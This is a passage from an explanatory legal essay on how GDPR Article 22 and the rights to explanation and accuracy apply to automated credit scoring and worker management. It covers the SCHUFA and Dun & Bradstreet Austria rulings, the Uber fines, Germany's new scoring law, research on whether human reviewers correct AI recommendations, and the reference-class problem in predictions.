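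Most arguments are about the word "solely". In the Article 29 Working Party's view, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. A lender's decisions are therefore still solely automated if a clerk confirms them without reviewing them.

### The exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision on any of three grounds.

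| Exception | What must be true | Safeguards for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her | She can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision | The law itself must lay down suitable safeguards |
| Explicit consent | She has explicitly agreed to the decision | The same rights as under the contract exception |

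The law exception gives legislatures less freedom than its text suggests. The Court of Justice has held that an authorising law must give people the same three rights as the other exceptions, and must require controllers to use appropriate statistical methods, reduce errors and prevent discriminatory effects. The recital mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a typical use of this exception, and adds that solely automated decisions should not concern children.

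Article 22(4) is stricter about special category data. To base automated refusals on health records, a lender would need the applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. The contract exception alone would not be enough.

None of these exceptions is a legal ground for processing, so a lender that relies on one still needs a ground under Article 6.

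### SCHUFA

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks and other companies with scores that estimate how likely consumers are to pay. As the Court of Justice describes it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA's method is a group-level inference. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

A woman known in the case as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused it after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

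In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who rejected it in 2020. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case gave the Court its first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

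If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the law would have a gap. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but would not have had to explain the logic because it had made no decision. The bank might have had a duty to explain, but it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ would thus have lost a right she would have had if a single company had done both jobs. The Court of Justice also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation.

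On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that the score itself was a decision, reading the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It found the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received an insufficient score almost always refused the loan. The Court spent little time on "solely automated" because the question referred to it already described the calculation as automated.

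The ruling shifted the prohibition from the bank to the credit agency. SCHUFA therefore needed its own exception, but it usually had no contract with the people it scored. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible exception, section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which covers scoring. It doubted that section 31 was valid, partly because the provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges, but noted that without a valid exception SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

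### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The ruling covers a bank that nearly always refuses people with low scores, but the Court gives no percentage below which reliance on the score stops being strong. At one point the Court describes the score as playing a "determining role", which sounds more demanding than "draws strongly", but the Court does not distinguish the two.

The test also makes the legality of a calculation depend on how the customer uses the result. A credit agency may sell the same score to a bank that applies a rigid cut-off and to a phone company that only asks low scorers for a deposit. The calculation could then be an automated decision when the bank uses it but not when the phone company does, and the agency may not know how each customer uses the score. A cautious agency could treat every score as a decision or require its customers by contract to look at other evidence,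 but a busy loan officer may still rely on the score alone.

A regulator could measure how much loan officers rely on a score by comparing applicants just below and just above a threshold. Applicants with scores of 7.9% and 8.1% are almost equally risky, so an officer who judged each case on its merits would treat them much alike. If officers accept 95% of applicants just below 8% and 5% of those just above it, they are deciding by the threshold. If acceptance falls gradually as scores rise, they may be weighing other things. This comparison is better evidence of reliance than the share of refusals that officers reverse, because a low share may mean either that they defer to the score or that the score is usually right.

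The ruling's implications for a lender that calculates its own scores are less certain. The Court's answer mentions only credit agencies that send scores to third parties, and the gap in access to information does not arise when one company both calculates the score and uses it. But the Court's broad definition of a decision and its concern about circumvention would apply equally to two departments of one bank. Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw wider consequences on the day of the ruling. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for other people's decisions.

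If the ruling extends to internal scores, the lender can't avoid Article 22 by adding a loan officer who nearly always follows the model. Even if it doesn't, Article 22 may still apply under the Working Party's test, because such an officer contributes nothing meaningful to the decision. The ruling and the test could lead to different results for an officer who studies each file carefully but still gives the score decisive weight.

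### German courts and the new scoring law

Someone who wants an explanation from SCHUFA must show that a company drew strongly on her score, even though she was not there when the company made its decision. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, examined how German courts had handled such claims. The title means "the principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the rule that national courts must make EU rights effective.

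On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four such cases back to the appeal court in Dresden (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant, who had received a table of all the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over twelve months. The stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in replies to the same bank, with no explanation of the difference.

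The Federal Court made the claimants' task easier. According to Pfitzer, it can be enough that a refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. A person refused a loan the day after applying would not have to find out how the bank works internally, but she would still need a refusal or a similar result. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), regards the judgments as dangerous for the future, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model in dispute. A rule that requires harm first does little for people who want to check a score before they apply for a loan.

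The German parliament meanwhile replaced section 31 with a new provision, section 37a, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The government had published the act in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), its official gazette, in May. Section 37a uses the law exception in Article 22 to permit automated decisions based on scores, and covers both calculating a score and using it. Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report with the provision's text, sets these limits:

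- Scorers may not use special category data, age, sex, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or addresses.
- They may not score minors.
- They must be able to show, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the data they use are relevant to the behaviour they predict.
- A credit agency may count an unpaid debt only in listed circumstances, for example if a court has confirmed it or the debtor has acknowledged it.
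- The person can contest a decision based on the score, give her point of view and have a human decide.

Scorers could avoid the old ban on scores based solely on addresses by adding one more trait. The committee closed that loophole because of the risk of discrimination. It also excluded bank transactions because they reveal a lot about how someone lives.

If the lender operated in Germany, it would have to reconsider its three traits. It could probably show that a prepaid phone and a midnight application are statistically relevant. It is less clear that it could use a recent move, because it learns of the move from a change of address, and the text is unclear on whether "address data" includes that. If it does, the lender would have to retrain its model without that trait, and some of the 1,000 applicants might then fall below the threshold.

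The AfD, a far-right opposition party, argued in committee that the new rule would achieve little. Section 37a does not change the contract and consent exceptions, so a lender could offer better terms to people who consent to the use of the excluded data. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. But a regulator would have to prove that case by case, so the objection has some force.

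A week after the law took effect, Germany's data protection authorities tried to limit the harm it could cause. In Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), they agreed that section 37a is only an exception to Article 22 and that every scorer also needs a legal ground under Article 6. They expect scorers who rely on legitimate interests to consider why the law excludes certain data and debts when weighing those interests, even if a human makes the final decision. They expect much the same of scorers who claim the processing is necessary for a contract or a legal duty. They did not extend this to scorers who rely on consent, which leaves the AfD's objection largely unanswered.

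The authorities could not simply apply the list of banned data to all scoring. The Court of Justice had held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that member states may not add their own conditions to the grounds of consent, contract and legitimate interests, or fix the outcome of the balancing test in advance. National legislators can therefore set firm conditions for automated decisions, but have much less control over scores that humans use to make decisions.

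### Filters that decide before a human looks

Many organisations use software for some stages of a decision and people for others. Binns and Veale examine how Article 22 applies to such multi-stage profiling in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They argue that courts will find it hard to develop clear, fair and consistent rules.

Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job. A model ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 100 applications, and a manager hires one person after interviews. A human chose whom to hire, but the model alone rejected 4,900 people. A court may find plenty of human involvement if it looks at the process as a whole, but if it looks at what happened to each applicant, the process was solely automated for all but the top 100.

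The applicant-by-applicant view fits Article 22 better, because the right belongs to each data subject and a recruiter who never opened an applicant's file could not have changed the outcome for that person. But the employer must inform people about automated decisions when it collects their data, and under this view it cannot tell which applicants need the safeguards until the model has ranked them. In practice, it would have to treat all 5,000 applicants as potentially subject to an automated decision.

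Binns and Veale also ask whether a decision's significance depends on its potential or actual effects on a person. A fraud model may send one loan application in twenty to an investigator and approve the rest immediately. Only the investigator can refuse a loan, so every purely automated outcome is favourable. Article 22 may then apply to no one if only actual effects count, but to every applicant if potential effects count, including those approved immediately.

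An early stage can also limit the choices a human has later. A loan officer who may lend only up to a limit set by the model can offer the applicant less than that limit, but not more. *OQ v Land Hessen* partly addresses this problem by allowing a court to treat an early score as the decision if the score determines what happens afterwards.

The ruling works less well when influence is spread over many stages. A lender might buy five scores from five companies (for income, stability, fraud, spending and location) and give them equal weight. Together the scores determine the result, but the lender does not draw strongly on any one of them, so perhaps no supplier has taken a decision. The lender would still be responsible for a fully automated refusal, but it would not know how its suppliers had calculated the scores, which is the gap the Court wanted to close.

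### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to assess the work of actual human reviewers. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had sued, with the support of a British drivers' union, to find out how the companies' software managed them. Both companies had their European data operations in the Netherlands.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that specialised staff then investigated. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had to provide evidence of what the reviewers did in these cases and what qualified them to do it, rather than simply assert that it had a review team.

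The court also treated Uber's automated allocation of rides and calculation of fares as significant decisions because they affect what a driver earns, even though drivers might not recognise them as decisions. One dispatch may be worth only a few euros, but the system allocates rides many times a day. At least for workers, this answers the argument companies could otherwise make that each automated step is too small to be significant.

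The ruling on Ola is closer to group-level inference than the Uber case, where the accusations were about particular trips that a driver could try to explain. Ola assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and the court ordered the company to explain how it used them in automated decisions about work. A fraud probability, like a 12% default rate, can count against someone who has done nothing wrong.

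### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) dates the decision to 17 August. The only larger GDPR fine has been Meta's, at €1.2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020 and passed it to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines from the same proceedings: €10 million in 2023 for poorly informing drivers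 and €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

The latest fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The French regulator described a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed, but no court has yet given a final ruling.

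Breaches of Article 22 carry the GDPR's higher maximum fine, which Article 83 sets at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The 4% limit is greater only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A lender with a turnover of €50 million would face a maximum of €20 million, or 40% of its turnover, although Article 83 also requires fines to be proportionate. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion and its maximum fine at about €1.78 billion. The actual fine was 46% of that maximum. The regulator has not said how much of it was for the automated decisions and how much was for the lack of information, so the fine for breaching Article 22 alone is unknown.

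The case has only limited bearing on group-level inference. A driver's rating is an average of customers' opinions of that driver. It may be unfair because customers can be prejudiced, but it describes the driver's own work rather than that of similar drivers. The fraud suspicions may have come from patterns learned from other drivers or from simple rules, such as a limit on cancelled trips. It is unclear which from the regulators' accounts, and they did not need to specify, because Article 22 applies to any automated evaluation, whatever the evidence behind it. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", not that Uber should have used different evidence.

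The lender is at risk because it too applies a fixed threshold without human review and denies people something important. Its best defence would be the contract exception, but if regulators or courts reject it, the soundness of the 12% rate will not make the refusals lawful.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Under Article 22, human review can take a decision outside the article's scope, and it is also the means of correcting automated decisions that an exception allows. The article's value therefore depends on what reviewers do when the software's advice is bad.

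*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. In the study, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending choices with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, choices were less biased by gender, though participants' own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

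Wilson and colleagues (2025) found even stronger deference in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to screen job candidates of different ethnic groups using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose the groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were screening for imaginary jobs and had little to lose from a bad choice, so real recruiters may be more careful.

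Better software can make reviewers less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI advice. Recruiters with the more accurate system judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker one, because they made less effort. A regulator should therefore not assume that a lender's staff will catch the errors an accurate model still makes.

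Some reviewers do notice mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had an advantage over most participants in experiments because they spoke to callers and could look up a family's history.

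*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most useful where the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

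A loan officer who sees only the score and the three traits has no good reason to depart from the score, even if she is conscientious and has full authority. Suppose she reviews the lender's 1,000 refusals and approves 200 of them. She cannot tell the applicants apart, so about 24 of the 200 will default. The lender earns 176*g* from the good loans, loses 276*g* on the defaults (24 × 11.5*g*) and ends up 100*g* worse off. To break even, she must choose a group in which no more than 16 default, which she can do only with further evidence, such as payslips or a conversation with the applicant.

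Time is another limit. The German committee that drafted section 37a estimated that people would contest about 20,000 scores a year, and allowed 15 minutes of staff time for each, including gathering the data and drafting a reply. That may be long enough to find a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, but is unlikely to be long enough to reassess whether a person will repay.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes more broadly that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them, so a reviewer may make a flawed system look safe. Green argues that public bodies should prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. Applied to Article 22, this would mean asking the lender for evidence that its officers catch errors, as well as a job description that gives them the power to do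 so.

On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in hiring, including decisions made with AI, as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that volunteer will examine how employers use tools that screen candidates, and whether employers respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. The authorities will have to decide whether a recruiter who reads only the shortlist has reviewed the candidates who are not on it.

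## What a person can find out about the reasons for a score

A refused loan applicant can give a human reviewer useful facts only if she knows what counted against her. For example, if the lender tells her that her prepaid phone raised her risk score, she can explain that she arrived from abroad last month. She can do little more than ask the lender to look again if it says only that she did not meet its criteria.

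### The duty to explain the logic

Three articles of the GDPR require controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for the information, including after a refusal.

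The duty applies "at least" to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. A lender whose officers genuinely review each score can argue that it must give applicants a copy of their data, including the score, but need not explain the reasoning behind the score. A competent reviewer may improve the decision, but the applicant may then learn less about how it was made.

Lawyers argued for years about whether these articles contain a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 mentions such a right, but Article 22 does not list it among its safeguards. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the right did not exist and that controllers only had to describe in general terms how their systems worked. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. Custers observed in 2018 that few scholars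 thought controllers had to reveal their algorithms, the weight given to each item of data or other people's records.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice settled most of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

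CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand her score. The judgment became final, but the agency told CK nothing new. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, still decided that the agency had complied.

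CK then sued the council, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what CK needed to know. The expert said she needed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court had reason to distrust the agency's account, which suggested that CK's credit was very good.

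On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people comment on a decision and contest it, and that someone who does not know why a company refused her cannot properly do either.

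A company does not give an applicant a sufficient explanation by sending her its algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because she cannot use that information. A controller also cannot refuse to explain its model on the ground that it is too complex. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore give an explanation that is simpler than the model but still accurate. The Court did not say how closely the explanation must match the model.

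The Court of Justice suggested telling CK how far a change in her data would have altered the result, as one possible form of explanation. The Vienna court could find this sufficient. If the phone operator had received a different assessment from the one CK saw, she could also demand that assessment and an explanation of the difference.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so the controller risks little by handing the material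 over.

Some of the lender's secrets have commercial value. A competitor could work out from the 8% threshold that the lender loses 11.5 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. A court could let the lender name the three traits and describe the threshold only as "our limit". The lender might also fear that applicants would game the model, for example by applying with a friend's contract phone. That risk supports secrecy, but it also casts doubt on using a trait that people can fake so easily.

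The procedure still puts the applicant at a disadvantage, because she cannot answer reasons that only a judge has read. The procedure also applies to the expert's list of other scores. The Court did not say that CK must receive that list, and the Vienna court could let her see all, part or none of it.

### How national courts have applied the ruling

Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association about access requests in credit scoring. The Federal Administrative Court had put another person's complaint on hold until the Court of Justice decided CK's case, and on 28 May 2025 it applied the ruling to that complaint. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a credit agency had answered an access request in 2018 with three pages and denied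 making automated decisions. It emerged only during the court proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018.

The agency claimed a trade secret, but it did not specify what was secret or submit the material, despite repeated requests from the court. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring. The agency also had to state more precisely why it processed the complainant's data, because "providing credit information" was too vague.

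The scores in that case indicated very good credit. A complainant with such scores might now find it hard to obtain an explanation, because Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires a specific automated decision that significantly affected the person. In June 2026 it overturned a judgment in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments after a bad report, but that possibility was not enough, and the lower court had not established whether the company had made any decision about him. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that Germany's October 2026 rulings on SCHUFA set a similar condition.

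Two German courts have been more specific about what an explanation must contain. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth heard the case of a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of about €3,000 and been refused each time. The court ordered a credit agency to list the data behind each score it had sent the banks and to state, for each item, what the score would have been without it. If several similar items make no difference individually, the agency must state what the score would have been without all of them. The court also awarded her €3,000 in damages.

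The administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in November 2025 on a case about a 2018 loan application. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA gave the applicant an 85.96% probability of paying, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The applicant had no negative entries and had met the commitments on a mortgage. The court required SCHUFA to rank the data by their influence on the score, explain why the data predict creditworthiness and say how changes to them would alter the score. SCHUFA must also explain why 85.96% counts as high risk, but it may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court allowed an appeal.

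### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender's model starts from a default risk of 3%. It adds six percentage points for a prepaid phone, two for a recent move and one for an application after midnight, so an applicant with all three traits has a predicted risk of 12%. The lender refuses her application and could explain the decision in four ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the lender tells her | Does it tell her that other people's defaults decided the matter? |
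|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | "We used your phone type, your address history and the time of your application." | No |
| Weights | "Your phone added six points, your move two and the time one." | No |
| Counterfactual | "With a contract phone you would have been accepted." | No |
| Group comparison | "Of 2,000 earlier borrowers with the same three traits, 240 defaulted." | Yes |

She can use the list of inputs to find factual errors, such as a move that never happened, but not to learn whether each item helped or hurt her score.

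She can see from the weights that the phone mattered most. The Bayreuth method gives the same answer here, since her score would be 6% without the prepaid phone, 10% without the move and 11% without the late hour. The method works less well if traits matter only in combination. If the model gave 12% to people with all three traits and 4% to everyone else, removing any one trait would lower her score by eight points. The three effects would then add up to 24 points, although her whole score is only 12%. Each figure would be correct, but together they would mislead her about how the model works.

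The counterfactual is short and easy to understand, and the Court of Justice has indicated that it may be sufficient. It is true of the model, since 6% is below the threshold. But it may lead her to think that her phone makes her unreliable, when getting a phone contract would not make her more likely to repay. The lender can also choose which change to mention. It could truthfully tell her that she would have been accepted with a contract phone and no recent move, but she would not learn that a contract phone alone would have been enough.

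She can learn only from the group comparison that the lender judged her by what other people did. She also learns from it that 1,760 of those 2,000 borrowers repaid, which gives her a reason to ask for a review and offer evidence that she resembles them. But she can't learn from it which trait counted most or what she could change. The lender could give her both the counterfactual and the group comparison in two sentences. In the Wiesbaden case, SCHUFA had said that borrowers of this bank's loan product generally default more often. PPC Land notes that this did not explain why this applicant scored badly.

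It is unclear whether the law requires a lender to disclose how it compared an applicant with earlier borrowers. This comparison is arguably one of the "principles actually applied", which the controller must explain, but the more specific passages of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concern the person's own data. The Wiesbaden court came closer to requiring disclosure, because SCHUFA can hardly explain why a trait predicts default without mentioning other borrowers. If a lender may keep its comparison groups secret, however, it could say that prepaid phones "indicate a higher risk" and leave out that 88% of the group repaid.

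### What companies disclose in practice

Most of the evidence comes from disputes, which probably makes companies look worse than they are, since people who get a good answer have no reason to complain. The answers in these disputes were mostly general. SCHUFA sent the applicant in the Wiesbaden case a list of the kinds of data it uses in scoring. In the Bayreuth case, the woman who sued could learn from the agency's general statements that defaults, insolvencies and frequent moves lower a score, but not how much any of them had affected hers. According to Blasek (2025), SCHUFA's six industry scores use more than 250 criteria, so an individual learns very little from a general list.

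Companies sometimes give an incomplete answer even on the second attempt. In a case the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) decided in December, the controller had added to its original answer, but the Austrian data protection authority still considered it incomplete.

Regulators have sometimes required less explanation than the courts. Hesse's data protection commissioner accepted SCHUFA's standard answer in 2020. The applicant got the Wiesbaden ruling five years later, more than seven years after the bank refused the loan. An explanation that late can still lead a company to correct its practice, but it is of little use to someone who needed the money in 2018.

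SCHUFA has since gone further than these rulings demand. In April 2025 it announced a new score with twelve criteria and published points, which people can calculate for themselves. *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that SCHUFA defended the new score in September against further accusations of opacity from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The published points let a person check that their score was added up correctly, but not whether earlier borrowers' repayments justify the points.

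### What one applicant cannot see

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 refused applicants compare their explanations, all of which mention a prepaid phone. They cannot tell whether the lender refuses everyone with a prepaid phone or accepts most of them, because they have no data on the people it accepted. They also cannot tell whether it refuses newcomers to the country more often than other people who are equally likely to repay. They would need the traits and results of many other applicants to find out, and Article 15 does not entitle them to that data.

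The expert's list in CK's case would have helped a little. With a year of scores and the data behind them, someone could check whether the agency treated similar people alike. To check whether the scores were right, they would also need to know who later paid.

A data protection authority can get this information, because the GDPR entitles it to all the data it needs for its work. It could examine a whole year of decisions while handling one complaint. But the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* only requires it to decide how much the complainant may see. The separate right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act also belongs to individuals.

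Orders that do more than require an explanation can also be limited to one person. In September 2025, the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about one complainant for automated decisions without the complainant's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The order covers that person's data, so other people whom the agency scores in the same way would need their own orders.

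## Whether a prediction about one person can be inaccurate

KSV1870, the credit agency that the Austrian authority barred from scoring one complainant, had given that person a score of 403. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, this score represented a 3.53% probability of default within 12 months, and an energy company rejected the complainant within minutes because of it. If the complainant went on to pay their bills, that would not show that the 3.53% estimate was wrong, since the agency expected more than 96 in every 100 people with that score to pay.

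Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purposes for which a controller uses them. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and Article 16 lets people demand a correction. These rules are harder to apply to a prediction such as "12% likely to default" than to a date of birth, because one person's behaviour can only refute a forecast of 0% or 100%.

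### Wrong inputs and bad calibration

A score can be wrong because the data behind it are wrong. Suppose the lender recorded a prepaid phone for an applicant who has a phone contract. Correcting the record lowers her score from 12% to 6%, and she gets the loan. Custers warns that small mistakes can grow when organisations reuse inferred data as inputs for further profiling. If another company has already bought her 12% score, correcting the lender's file may not correct that company's copy.

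The data may also be right and the model badly calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the people who get a score *s*, the share who default is also *s*:

P(default | score = *s*) = *s*.

If only 60 of the 1,000 applicants with a score of 12% would default, the score is twice as high as it should be. This can happen even if the model was right when the lender built it, for example because prepaid phones have since become popular with people who pay reliably. A model could also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between applicants, if it gave all of them the average default rate of 4%.

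The lender cannot check its calibration above the 8% threshold without lending to people it would normally refuse. It could lend to a random 200 of the 1,000. If 12% is right, the test would cost the lender about 100*g* and lead to about 24 defaults, though the number would usually be anywhere between 15 and 33. If the true rate were 7%, low enough for everyone in the group to get a loan, the number of defaults would fall below 15 only slightly more than half the time. So the lender could pay for the test and still miss an error that matters to all 1,000 applicants.

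### The nurse with a prepaid phone

A third kind of error can occur when the inputs are right and the model is calibrated. Suppose one of the 1,000 applicants in the group with a 12% default rate has been a hospital nurse for 15 years. The lender's records contain 1,500 long-serving nurses, of whom 30 (2%) defaulted. Both rates are correct, but the lender would refuse her at 12% and accept her at 2%.

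Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that every individual belongs to countless classes, and that the frequency of an outcome may differ between them. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the nurse, that would ideally be long-serving nurses with all three traits. But if the lender has records of only ten such people and one defaulted, the measured rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25% to about 45%. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough, so the lender has to choose.

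The lender could instead combine the two larger groups. Default odds are 4 to 96 for all borrowers, 12 to 88 for people with the three traits and 2 to 98 for long-serving nurses. If the three traits and the job are statistically independent among people who default, and also among people who repay, the nurse's odds are

(12/88) × (2/98) ÷ (4/96) ≈ 0.067,

which is a default risk of about 6.3%. She would get the loan. The assumption may be false, though. Perhaps nurses often apply after midnight because they work late shifts, in which case the hour reveals less about them than about other people and her risk is lower still. Or perhaps a nurse who still has a prepaid phone after 15 years of steady pay has money problems, and her risk is higher. The rates for the two groups cannot show which is true.

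The lender's 12% can therefore be accurate about people with three traits but a poor basis for a decision about the nurse. Whether it is also inaccurate about her depends on what the score means in law.

### How far the accuracy principle extends

The Court of Justice judges whether data are accurate in light of the purpose for which they were collected. In *Nowak*, a candidate's wrong exam answers were not inaccurate data, because they showed the examiner what he knew. The Court applied the same test in *Deldits* (2025). Hungary had granted an Iranian refugee asylum because of his transgender identity, but had registered him as female. The Court's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) explains that if the register was meant to identify him, the relevant fact appeared to be the gender he lived in. Hungary could ask him for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof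 of surgery.

Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, infer from *Nowak* that the required accuracy should rise with the seriousness of the consequences for the person. A film recommendation may often be wrong without harming anyone, while a score that a lender uses to estimate risk and decide on a loan should meet a higher standard. But neither the GDPR nor any regulator has specified a level of accuracy.

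Everyone agrees that people can have wrong input data corrected. In the SCHUFA case, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, seemed to think that the right ended there, since he mentioned correction only where the data used for scoring were inaccurate. The Court did not repeat this limit, but it had no need to decide the point because the case was about Article 22. The Article 29 Working Party had already said that the right also covers the score itself. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the Court's rulings as excluding opinions and assessments from the right, but Häuselmann and Custers reject this reading because Article 16 covers all inaccurate personal data.

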